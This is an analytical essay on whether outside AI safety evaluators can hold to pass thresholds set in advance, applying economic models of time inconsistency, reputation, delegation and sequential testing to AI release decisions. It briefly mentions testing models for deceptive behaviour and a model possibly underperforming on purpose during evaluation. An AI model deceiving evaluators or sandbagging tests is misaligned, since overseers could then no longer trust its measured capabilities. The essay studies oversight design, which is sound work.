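# Can outside safety evaluators of AI developers commit to a pass threshold in advance?

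## What a pass threshold is and what it means to commit to one

An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's systems or reviews its claims about their safety. A pass threshold is the result that a system, or the argument for its safety, must reach before training, release or internal use may proceed. An evaluator can announce a threshold while the developer is still building the system, but may not hold to it once the system is finished and the launch date is close. Economists have studied the same problem in governments and central banks since the 1970s.

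Much of the field consists of small research organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could speed up AI research. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. SecureBio, another non-profit, tests them for knowledge and skills that would help someone make a biological weapon. Governments also run institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members of the network. Commercial firms have joined more recently. In September 2026 Anthropic,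 the developer of the Claude models, announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Before a release, evaluators give the model questions and long practical tasks, often using a version without its safety filters. They also try to break the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts this work by purpose: confirming the developer's own tests, checking the same safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. After a release, evaluators can test the version customers use, review the developer's written risk reports or investigate an accident. METR's *Featured Research* page lists all of these, including assessments of the Chinese DeepSeek models made without the company's involvement.

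### Who owns the threshold, who measures, who decides

A pass decision involves three roles: setting and revising the threshold, measuring the system against it, and deciding what follows from the result. A public licensing authority may hold all three roles, but an external AI evaluator usually only does the measuring.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026, shows the usual split between developer and outside evaluator. OpenAI set the threshold in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, which is its published policy on capability thresholds, evaluations and the safeguards that follow. SecureBio did some of the measuring, for which OpenAI switched off its biological content filters. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that the model beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge tests. OpenAI then decided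 the outcome. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biological and chemical risk and judged its safeguards sufficient. The US government had no threshold of its own but still influenced the release, because OpenAI complied when it asked for the model to go first to a small group of partners.

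Other developers also keep the decision inside the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Under these frameworks, for example, Cohere's chief scientist, Microsoft's executive officers, Amazon's senior leadership and Naver's board make the final decision at their respective companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over their evaluators.

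When someone else can rewrite the threshold, an external evaluator can commit only to its own part of the work: which tests it will run, what result it will call alarming, and whether it will publish. SecureBio, for instance, has published rules under which it takes no funding that depends on its results and lets developers redact confidential business information but not unfavourable findings.

### Capability thresholds, pass thresholds and the if-then form

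A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Crossing one does not count as a pass. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation called for stronger safeguards during development and before release. Whether Astra could be released still depended on those safeguards.

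In the usual sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. A model can therefore pass either by staying below the capability threshold or by crossing it and meeting the standard for safeguards.

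That standard is often much vaguer than the tests of ability. OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When SecureBio tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models on the same test refuse over 90%. SecureBio gave no minimum acceptable rate in its summary, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not set one. Under a standard this vague, a developer can accept weaker safeguards without changing the wording.

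Developers usually connect dangerous abilities to safeguards through an if-then commitment, under which a model that can do X must have safeguard Y, and the developer waits if Y is not ready. In an example from a 2024 primer by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give him a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the deployed model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that would let them remove its refusals. A developer that cannot provide Y should neither deploy nor store the model.

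Nobody can run the real experiment for X, so evaluators use easier substitutes, such as questions about laboratory biology. A model that does badly on these tests is probably far from X, but doing well doesn't show that it has reached X. Developers therefore leave a buffer by requiring safeguards once the tests suggest that X is near. The buffer is sensible, but a developer whose model triggers the requirement can later argue, perhaps correctly, that the model still cannot do X.

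Staged thresholds apply the if-then form at increasing levels of danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two stages. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a "Critical" model could open unprecedented routes and needs them during development too. In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, part of the appeal of the if-then form is that people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do.

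### Commitment and time inconsistency

In the phrase "if-then commitment", "commitment" means little more than a published promise. Economists use the word more strictly, for an arrangement that makes a party keep to an announced rule even when it would later prefer to break it. Such arrangements are needed because of time inconsistency, where the best rule to announce is no longer the best rule to follow later.

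The classic treatment is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Kydland and Prescott, which uses a flood plain as one example. Suppose society is best off with no houses there, but dams and levees are worth building once there are houses to protect. The government announces that it won't build any. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere, and the government would never have to follow through. But people expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build there, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. A law against building houses on the plain would have prevented this.

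Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when the government knows the effects of its actions, takes the whole future into account and has aims that everyone shares. By the time it decides about the levees, people have already built the houses, and it has no reason to consider how the expectation of levees led them to do so. The background paper for the two economists' Nobel Prize (2004) extends the point to tax rates and monetary policy. For an AI evaluator, the corresponding worry is that a developer who expects leniency will put in less safety effort, the costly work of making a system safer before anyone judges it.

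A rule can allow for changing circumstances and still bind. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe different responses to different situations, provided that it fixes them in advance. AI policies can do this with an escape clause, a condition written beforehand under which a threshold may change. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests letting a developer stop following its commitments if an actor that does not follow them is close to building more capable models. How binding the threshold remains depends largely on who judges whether the condition has been met. If the developer is the judge, it may be almost as free as it would be with no rule.

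### Five ways to relax a threshold

A relaxation is any change that makes passing easier, and it need not touch the headline number. Take an imaginary rule. From January, a developer may neither release a model nor use it internally unless outside testers, given twenty working days, get dangerous advice from it in fewer than 1% of attempts. Someone could relax the rule through:

- the bar, by raising the limit from 1% to 5%;
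- the scope, by applying the rule to public releases only, so that internal use escapes it;
- the test, by giving the testers five days, or fewer tools;
- the date, by starting in July, after the next launch;
- the consequence, by sending the board a report about a failing model where the rule used to stop the release.

Raising a capability threshold, by contrast, relaxes the standard, because a model must then be more dangerous before stronger safeguards are required. Magic, a developer of coding models, said in a policy quoted by METR that it might raise its threshold, with its board's approval and advice from outside experts, if public evidence showed that models above the threshold were safe.

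Outsiders are less likely to notice a weaker test than a new threshold, because the published number stays the same. NPR reported that before the release of Astra, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days of testing, reduced the scope of its assessment, and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. A short window can make passing easier even if nobody intends it to, because testers with less time are likely to find less.

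### Telling relaxation from learning

A threshold that can be revised may also be better than a fixed one, because its early mistakes can be corrected. Developers published the first of these frameworks only in 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment primer warned that many of the early tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

The reason for changing a threshold is the most useful evidence of whether the change was justified. Suppose an evaluator finds that a biology test measures textbook knowledge and reveals little about the ability to make a weapon. That finding would have justified a revision even before anyone knew how the new model had scored. A looming launch or an expensive safeguard makes the old threshold harder to comply with, but doesn't show that it was wrong. It also helps to know whether the developer replaced the protection it dropped with another, and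 whether anyone without a stake in the launch approved the change.

The timing and direction of a revision are weaker evidence. A change made before testing starts deserves more trust than one made after a model has come close to the threshold. But developers probably learn most about a threshold when a model gets near it, so a late revision does not prove bad faith. Over several revisions, honest learning should tighten some requirements and loosen others, though if the first version was deliberately cautious, most corrections would loosen it.

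All of this depends on dated records. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to keep a changelog of how and why they updated their frameworks, according to the passages that METR reproduces. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. In both cases the developer explains its own change. An external evaluator's dated results would be better evidence of what the developer knew when it moved the threshold, but the evaluator has such results for an unreleased model only if the developer granted it access.

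## Why an evaluator may lower the bar after the developer has done its work

In the case Kydland and Prescott describe, the government builds levees because the houses already stand. An evaluator of a finished model is in much the same position, and a small example with invented numbers shows when this causes problems. The evaluator in the example cares only about the public, sets the threshold itself and has the final say on release. Few AI evaluators have that much power, but the example assumes it to show that the evaluator ends up too lenient even without bribery, commercial pressure or a developer overruling the result.

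### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 to the public, not counting harm. The developer chooses between high and low safety effort. Expected harm is 4 after high effort and 8 after low effort. Approval is worth 9 to the developer, and high effort reduces its payoff by 3. For now, assume the evaluator can see the developer's effort.

| | Evaluator passes the model | Evaluator refuses it |
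|---|---|---|
| High effort | public 6, developer 6 | public 0, developer −3 |
| Low effort | public 2, developer 9 | public 0, developer 0 |

If the evaluator can bind itself to pass only high effort, the developer gets 6 for doing the work and 0 otherwise, so it does the work and the public gets 6.

Without that bond, we can solve the example by starting from the last decision. If the developer submits a low-effort model, passing it gives the public 10 − 8 = 2 and refusing it gives 0, so the evaluator passes it. The developer expects this. It can get 9 for low effort or 6 for high effort, so it chooses low effort, and the public gets 2. The evaluator made the better choice once the model was submitted, but the public got 4 less than it would have from high effort because the developer didn't believe the evaluator would refuse.

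If harm after low effort were 12, passing the model would leave the public worse off by 2. The evaluator would refuse even without a prior commitment, and the developer, knowing this, would make the effort. So the threshold needs protection only against near misses, models that fall short of it but are still better released than shelved. Among near misses, the public's loss grows with the harm, from 2 when low-effort harm is 6 to 5.9 when it is 9.9. Above 10 the loss disappears, because refusal becomes credible. Nobody can estimate the harm from an AI model this precisely, so a developer has a strong reason to argue an estimate of 11 down to 9.

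Instead of refusing for good, the evaluator could send the model back and ask for the missing work, which the developer would still rather do than lose the approval. The public would then get 6 minus the harm from the delay, so sending the model back is better for the public than passing it whenever that harm is less than 4. This option seems to narrow the problem a good deal. A better filter on dangerous questions might take a week, and an evaluator can credibly wait that long, but waiting is much harder if the developer has to train the model again.

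### When the test can be wrong

Evaluators usually see test results and have to guess at the effort behind them. Suppose a high-effort model fails the test with probability q, while a low-effort model passes with probability 0.1. A binding rule now says that the evaluator releases whatever passes and nothing else. High effort gives the developer 9(1 − q) − 3 on average, and low effort gives it 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. High effort is the better choice only if

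9(1 − q) − 3 > 0.9, which means q < 5.1/9, or about 0.57.

When q is below that limit, the public gets 6(1 − q), which is 4.8 when q is 0.2 and about 2.6 just short of the limit. Above the limit, the developer stops trying. One in ten low-effort models then passes, and each one that passes is worth 2 to the public, so the public gets 0.2 on average. It would have gotten 2 from an evaluator with no rule. Holding firmly to a threshold is therefore worse than leniency if the test is bad enough.

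False passes also lower the limit on q, which would drop to about 0.37 if low-effort models passed 30% of the time. Cutting the testing period short can therefore also weaken the developer's incentive to do the work.

Test error also makes it harder for the evaluator to keep to its threshold. If developers believe the rule will be enforced, they all make the effort, so every failure is a false alarm, and the evaluator can work this out. The public now loses 6 when the evaluator refuses a failed model, compared with 2 when it refused a model known to be low-effort. A developer that blames the test for its model's failure will always be right as long as evaluators reject that argument. Once they start accepting it, developers can skip the work, and the argument is no longer true.

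### Reputation

An evaluator who will judge many models has a reason to refuse a low-effort one. Suppose developers expect firmness until they see the evaluator pass a low-effort model, and expect leniency from then on. Assume again that everyone can see effort. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit at the next launch. Passing a low-effort model gives the evaluator a benefit of 2 now and 2 at every later launch, worth 2/(1 − d). Refusing it gives nothing now and 6 at every later launch, worth 6d/(1 − d). The evaluator does at least as well by refusing if d is at least 1/3.

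A permanent institution can easily meet this requirement, but a small organisation on a short contract will find it harder, because d also has to account for the chance that the evaluator won't be asked to judge another launch. An evaluator that values the next launch at 0.9 of this one, but has only a 35% chance of being asked to judge it by its own estimate, has a d of 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 and gives in. Noisy tests raise the required d further. With q at 0.2, holding firm means giving up 6 at each false alarm to keep an average of 4.8 per launch instead of 2, which is worthwhile only if d is at least about 0.68.

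Economists studied these remedies for central banks in the 1980s. Central banks are tempted to create surprise inflation, which can raise employment for a while once workers and firms have signed contracts in money terms. People come to expect it, and the country ends up with inflation but no extra jobs. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a December 1986 conference paper, Rogoff found reputation an attractive remedy because it needs no particular legal set-up, but also a fragile one. Models of reputation typically have many equilibria, and in one of them no reputation ever develops. Likewise, in the example above, if developers expect leniency whatever the evaluator does, refusing a model today brings the evaluator no later benefit.

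Rogoff concludes that rules should be simple, so that the public can tell when the authority has broken one, and that long terms of office, perhaps overlapping, give officials more reason to care about later rounds. The first lesson is hard for AI evaluators to apply, because a developer can learn that an evaluator held firm with a competitor only if somebody publishes the threshold, the result and the decision. Confidentiality terms often cover at least one of these.

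### A stricter delegate

Another remedy is to give the decision to someone whose preferences differ from the public's. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The banker keeps inflation low without a binding rule because he prefers to, and people expect him to do so.

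In the example, suppose the delegate counts each unit of harm w times. He refuses a low-effort model if 8w is more than 10, which means w is above 1.25. He passes a high-effort model if 4w is less than 10, which means w is below 2.5. If w is between 1.25 and 2.5, the developer makes the effort and the public gets 6. If w is above 2.5, the delegate refuses every model, and the developer makes no effort because it knows this.

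When something unexpected happens, a strict delegate may refuse a release that would benefit the public. Suppose the developer has done the work, but a flaw discovered late raises expected harm from 4 to 6. Release would still bring the public a net benefit of 4. A delegate with w = 2 computes 10 − 12 = −2 and refuses, while one with w = 1.3 computes 10 − 7.8 = 2.2 and approves. The best delegate is therefore only slightly stricter than he needs to be. Rogoff similarly concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because a stricter one lets employment swing too much after large supply shocks.

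Later work suggested a different kind of strictness. According to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, a central bank with the public's own weights but a lower inflation target does better than Rogoff's banker, at least where unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. In the example, the counterpart is a delegate who weighs harm as the public does but requires a net benefit of, say, at least 3. He approves the high-effort model (6) and rejects the low-effort one (2). He also approves the model with the late flaw, which is still worth 4. If an epidemic raised the value of release from 10 to 14, he would approve even the low-effort model, now worth 6 to the public, while the delegate with w = 2 would reject it.

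A delegate may not keep its authority after its first unpopular refusal. Some economists held that a central bank's independence is only nominal, because the government will overrule the bank as soon as their interests really conflict. Rogoff replied that delegation can help even if the legislature may revoke it, provided that revoking it takes time, as committee hearings and debates do in the United States. An external evaluator would need similar protection, such as a contract that the developer cannot end, or a mandate that it cannot narrow, before the launch in question is over.

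### A penalty for relaxing

A third party could instead penalize the evaluator for passing a model that misses the threshold. If everyone can see the developer's effort, any penalty above 2 is enough to hold the evaluator to the threshold, because the public gains only 2 from letting a low-effort model through. If the evaluator sees only a noisy test result, the penalty has to exceed 6, because the evaluator believes that each failure it excuses is a false alarm.

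A smaller penalty can be useful if the evaluator can investigate a failure and find out what the developer did, but cannot prove it to outsiders. If the penalty is 3, the evaluator will refuse a careless developer, because 2 is less than 3, but will pay the penalty to release a careful developer's work, because 6 is more than 3. The developer can therefore count on approval if it makes the effort. With q at 0.2, the evaluator pays the penalty one time in five. Even if the payment is pure waste, the public is left with 6 − 0.6 = 5.4, compared with 4.8 under the rule that allows no exceptions.

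A penalty only helps if someone will impose it. If punishing the evaluator would harm or embarrass the enforcer, the enforcer will be tempted not to do it, and so will have the same commitment problem as the evaluator. Rogoff mentions an informal clause that seems to avoid this problem. In many countries, the head of the central bank loses his job if the currency is devalued. The penalty is easier to enforce because anyone can see a devaluation and the government may want someone to dismiss.

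Penalizing one way of lowering the bar also tempts an evaluator to use another. Rogoff notes that a government legally barred from using one distorting tax will rely more on others, for example by raising tariffs when it can no longer inflate. An evaluator that is penalized for changing the pass threshold, but not for accepting a shorter test, will probably accept the shorter test.

### Money already spent

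So far, the evaluator has been lenient because the finished model is worth something, however much the developer spent on it. But heavy early spending can also create this leniency, by making it cheap to finish a project that nobody should have started. Economists call the result a soft budget constraint. Kornai used the idea to describe state firms in socialist countries, which ran up losses because they expected the state to cover them. Maskin (1996) observed that the problem was widespread in the centralised economies of Eastern Europe and much rarer in the West. One possible reason was that socialist governments were ideologically committed to full employment.

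Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) offered an explanation that doesn't depend on ideology in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. A bank lends to entrepreneurs whose projects are either quick or slow. Each project needs one unit of capital per period. Quick projects take one period and slow ones take two, but the bank can't tell them apart at the start. Suppose a finished slow project returns 1.5. It costs 2, so the bank should never fund it. But once the bank has spent the first unit, spending a second returns 1.5, so the bank does better to finish the project. Entrepreneurs with slow projects know this and apply for the loan because they benefit personally from finishing.

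If the capital is instead split between two banks with one unit each, the first bank needs the second to help finance a slow project to completion. The second bank cannot see how carefully the first has supervised the work, and it will want a share of the return. The first bank then has less to gain from supervising, so it supervises less and the project is worth less. If the expected return falls from 1.5 to 0.9, nobody will put in the second unit, and entrepreneurs with slow projects will not seek funding in the first place. In this model, the banks' threat to stop funding slow projects is credible because splitting the capital makes continuing those projects less valuable.

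The same structure discourages slow but very profitable projects, because capable entrepreneurs who cannot count on a second loan choose quick, moderately profitable ones instead. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy can settle into a pattern of small lenders and short projects even when large lenders and long projects would leave everyone better off. An evaluator that never gives more time might similarly push developers away from slower research and towards safety measures that show results in a test by the launch date.

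The argument transfers to effort fairly easily. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that they could let the entrepreneur's hidden effort determine how long the project takes, and the threat of termination would serve the same purpose. It is less clear that a second evaluator would help. If two evaluators had identical aims and could each block release, both would gain 2 by passing the low-effort model, so both would pass it. The second helps only if it has different aims, or if getting two organisations to agree on an exception is so much trouble that they don't try.

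The problem gets worse if the decision-maker also cares about the other party's benefit. A lender that counts the entrepreneur's private benefit as well as its own profit refinances even more readily. In the safety example, an evaluator that adds the developer's 9 to the public's gain counts a total gain of 11 from passing a low-effort model. It would keep passing such models until expected harm exceeded 19. A developer that judges its own model counts this 9 from the start.

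### How much discretion to leave

An evaluator may change its mind because it has learned something, but all these remedies treat a later change of mind as a weakness. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how much freedom to leave to a decision-maker who is tempted but also better informed than whoever wrote the rule. Its main case is a person deciding how much to save. She knows that she will later be tempted to spend too much, but also that she will learn how much she needs to spend, for instance because she falls ill.

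Her true need to spend now is t, which only she will observe. In advance, she wants to maximize t·U(c) + W(k), where c is spending now, k is saving, and U and W give her satisfaction from each. When the time comes, she maximizes t·U(c) + b·W(k), where b is below 1 and a lower b means stronger temptation. She can limit her choices beforehand, but she cannot make the limits depend on t because nobody else can check it. If outsiders could verify her need, a contract could prescribe the right spending for each case, and she would not have to choose between commitment and flexibility.

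The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. If her true need is t, then when the time comes she behaves like an untempted person whose need is t/b. Suppose need can never exceed 1.5. If she chooses as though it were 1.7, she is certainly giving in to temptation, and removing that choice does no harm. Amador and colleagues show that the minimum should also constrain some people whose choices imply a need that is still possible. If the probability of greater need does not fall too steeply, the best arrangement is just a minimum, with complete freedom to save more.

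The minimum rises with temptation, so it binds in more cases as b falls. If need is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and b is 0.8, the condition that Amador and colleagues derive makes the minimum bind on everyone with a need above 1.0, which is half of all cases. It binds on about 86% when b is 0.6, and on everyone when b is 0.5 or lower, which leaves no discretion.

Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the results. Amador and colleagues had concluded that, with only two possible levels of need, the best arrangement never makes the person throw resources away. Ambrus and Egorov showed that it sometimes does, and that with a continuous range of needs it can make those with the greatest need do so. An exception that carries a penalty can be better than no exception, because people with a weak case won't accept the penalty to use it. The penalty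 of 3 in the safety example works the same way.

The natural equivalent for an evaluator is a fixed minimum, where it may ask for more but not less. It should have discretion only over what it cannot demonstrate to others. It can publish evidence that a test measures the wrong thing, so an escape clause can provide for that case in advance. A tester's hunch that a model was underperforming on purpose is harder to write into a rule. Rogoff warned that a clause vague enough to cover unforeseen events invites abuse, while a very detailed one is hard for outsiders to monitor.

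The translation assumes that evaluators err only towards leniency. That is plausible for an evaluator that depends on the developer for access or income, but an official who fears blame for an accident may be too strict, and a minimum standard does not prevent that. Evaluators also carry what they learn about one model over to the next. Halac and Yared extended the analysis to shocks that persist in this way, in the case of governments that are tempted to overspend and are bound by fiscal rules.

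### When a weak standard is worse than none

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on a product in turn. A general developer builds the base model and sets its initial safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for either company or both, and a company must meet its minimum or leave the market.

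In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, the two companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each company adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. If regulation requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the general developer can stop investing, because the specialist will still prefer meeting the standard alone to leaving the market. Final safety then falls to 0.49, the general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

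This result does not depend on the choice of numbers. In the one-dimensional version with squared costs, Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the companies share revenue, some standard just below the unregulated level of safety will backfire if it applies only to the specialist. A relaxed standard can therefore do more harm than no standard if it is both lower and exempts the company that builds the base model.

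Standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the final product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both companies would have liked this outcome without regulation, but neither could rely on it, because once the general developer has invested, the specialist gains by doing less than it promised. The regulation works as a commitment device between the companies, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask to be regulated. Their model assumes that the regulator never wavers and measures safety perfectly, so it shows how firm standards benefit the companies under them but doesn't explain how a regulator stays firm.

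### Rewards that fall over time

Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies commitment over a period of work. An investor offers an entrepreneur a share of the value of solving a problem. Both want a solution soon, but the entrepreneur alone does the work of thinking up new approaches, so she sticks with old ones for too long. The investor cannot see which approaches she is trying. A safety evaluator could be in a similar position, able to see whether a safeguard works but not how many alternatives the developer considered. However, Wu models innovation and doesn't mention safety evaluation.

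If the investor and the entrepreneur both know how hard the problem is, and the investor can only make an offer for the present moment, there is an equilibrium in which he offers the same share of the prize throughout. An investor who can commit to a whole schedule offers a share that starts higher and keeps falling. The falling share puts the entrepreneur under time pressure, so she tries more approaches early, and each stays useful later even if it doesn't succeed at once. In one of Wu's plotted examples, the share falls towards about 0.59 of the prize, the least that would keep her exploring.

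Uncertainty about difficulty has the opposite effect. As time passes without a solution, both sides grow more pessimistic, and the investor may have to raise the entrepreneur's share to keep him working. Wu isolates this effect by considering a single approach that everyone knows to be sound, and finds that the share rises over time. When both effects are present, the share can fall, rise and fall again, although the downward effect dominates in the long run if the problem is soluble. An investor who raises the share after a string of failures may therefore be following the best plan he could have announced at the start. Wu's analysis leaves out hard deadlines, so it doesn't directly support setting a fixed date after which a developer can no longer pass.

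## How an approval standard should move while evidence accumulates

In the effort model, the developer's costly work made the product safer, and the evaluator was tempted to accept too little of it. When the costly work is testing, the evaluator may instead be tempted to demand too much, because each extra test informs the evaluator but the applicant pays for it. Economists have mostly studied this problem with drug approval in mind. In their models, a company runs trials, the company and the regulator revise the probability that the drug is good, and the regulator approves it once that probability reaches a threshold.

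### Updating on test results

Suppose a good product gets a favourable result in two tests out of three, and a bad product in one out of three. A favourable result is then twice as likely to come from a good product, so by Bayes' rule it doubles the odds that the product is good. An unfavourable result halves them. Starting from even odds, one favourable result brings the odds to 2 to 1 (a 67% probability), and four in a row bring them to 16 to 1 (94%). A favourable result followed by an unfavourable one returns the odds to even (50%).

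The probability therefore depends only on the lead, meaning the number of favourable results minus the number of unfavourable ones. Approving at 94% is the same as approving at a lead of 4.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out what one person should do when they both pay for the tests and make the decision. The best plan is to approve if the evidence reaches an upper limit, give up if it falls to a lower one, and keep testing in between. Both limits stay fixed as evidence comes in. The models below divide Wald's problem between two parties who want different things.

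### Who can commit

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, give the testing to an applicant, who gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result, and the applicant can give up at any time. Three regimes differ in who can commit:

- Under applicant authority, the applicant may ask for approval only once, and the evaluator must say yes or no on the evidence so far.
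- Under no commitment, the evaluator can send the applicant back for more tests as often as it likes.
- Under evaluator commitment, the evaluator announces a standard at the start and keeps to it.

To see what standard each regime produces, suppose the evaluator gains 30 from approving a good product and loses 60 from approving a bad one. It breaks even when the probability that the product is good is two thirds, which corresponds to a lead of 1. The applicant gains 25 from approval, each test costs it 1, and neither side minds waiting. Under each standard, the applicant gives up once that is better for it than paying for another test.

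| Lead required | Probability at approval | Applicant gives up at a lead of | Evaluator's average payoff | Applicant's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | −3 | 0 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 80% | −3 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 89% | −2 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 94% | −2 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 97% | −1 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 98.5% | −1 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 99.2% | −1 | 7.4 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 99.6% | never starts | 0 | 0 |

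Under applicant authority, the applicant stops testing as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to approve, at a lead of 1, so the evaluator gains nothing on average. An evaluator that can commit to a threshold in advance requires a lead of 4. Requiring a lead of 5 would let fewer bad products through, but the applicant would give up after a single bad result, and too many good products would be lost.

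Without commitment, the evaluator in the example gains nothing either. Once the lead reaches 4, approving is worth 24.7 to it, while waiting for a lead of 5 is worth about 26. The same reasoning applies at every later point, because the evaluator loses nothing by waiting and the applicant pays for the tests. The applicant foresees this and never starts, so both get nothing. In Henry and Ottaviani's own model, both parties discount the future, so the evaluator eventually stops asking for more tests, and it does at least as well as under applicant authority. But it stops at a higher standard than the one it would have committed to, so both sides would gain if it could commit to being more lenient.

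This promise is also time-inconsistent, which is the problem developers are describing when they complain of moving goalposts. The evaluator prefers a stricter standard if the probability is higher when it sets that standard. In the example, an evaluator that could reset its standard at a lead of 3 would expect 23.8 from requiring a lead of 5 and 23.0 from keeping the requirement at 4.

The best regime for society depends on the cost of research. In the example, the two payoffs add up to 14.7 under applicant authority and 13.7 under evaluator commitment, so applicant authority is better. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this holds generally once research is costly enough. A strict evaluator makes applicants abandon good products too early and ignores what approval is worth to them. If tests were free, the ranking in the example would reverse, with totals of 27.5 under evaluator commitment and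 about 18.8 under applicant authority.

The ranking also depends on how much the evaluator has at stake. If its gains and losses in the example were ten times as large, its break-even point would stay the same, but commitment would score about 104, compared with about 15 for applicant authority. So the case for applicant authority is weak for AI systems that could do very large harm, unless testing is extremely expensive.

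Even in this model, commitment sometimes calls for a stricter standard. Henry and Ottaviani also consider an evaluator that counts the applicant's profits and research costs as well as the public's interest. If approval is lucrative enough, applicants run too many tests on poor prospects, and this evaluator should commit to a higher standard than it would apply without commitment. For the poorest prospects, it should set the standard so high that no applicant runs tests.

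Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, point out that Henry and Ottaviani's results depend on when each side may act. Under applicant authority, the evaluator cannot decide until the applicant applies. If it could, and waiting had any downside for it, it would decide at once, because the testing is worth nothing to it. Under no commitment, the applicant cannot stop testing without abandoning the product. If it could pause instead, many outcomes would be possible, from very little testing to almost full information. An AI developer can usually pause an outside evaluation and keep the model, so Henry and Ottaviani's single predicted standard is probably too precise for this case.

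### A bar that falls after bad results

Henry and Ottaviani allow only standards that stay the same throughout, but the evaluator in the example can do better with one that changes. With a required lead of 4, the applicant gives up at −2, and the evaluator gets nothing from products that fall that far. Suppose the evaluator announces at the start that if the lead reaches −2, the required lead will drop to 2. The applicant now carries on until −3. From −2, it has a 13% chance of reaching the new required lead, where the product is 80% likely to be good and approval is worth 12 to the evaluator. The evaluator's average payoff rises from 10.0 to 10.9, and the applicant's rises slightly too. The change doesn't reduce the evaluator's payoff from other products, because it applies only to those the applicant would have abandoned.

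McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, shows that when both sides start with the same information, the best rule an evaluator can commit to generally keeps the bar fixed until the applicant is about to quit, then lowers it just enough to keep the applicant testing, and never raises it. If the evidence gets bad enough, the evaluator lets the applicant quit. The bar therefore depends on the worst point the evidence has reached, not on how much time has passed or how much money has been spent.

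Outsiders may find it hard to see that the standard has fallen. In the example, an applicant at −2 needs four more favourable results than unfavourable ones to reach the new bar of 2, the same margin it needed at the start. As McClellan notes, allowing a second trial with the same pass mark as the first lowers the standard, because the applicant starts the second trial from a worse position. An evaluator that lets a developer retake a test on the same terms also lowers its standard, whether or not it means to.

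A lower bar also lets through more bad products. In the example, 6% of products approved at a lead of 4 are bad, compared with 20% at a lead of 2. McClellan's model therefore predicts more mistakes among products that took a long time to win approval. This pattern in an evaluator's record would not prove that the evaluator had given in to pressure.

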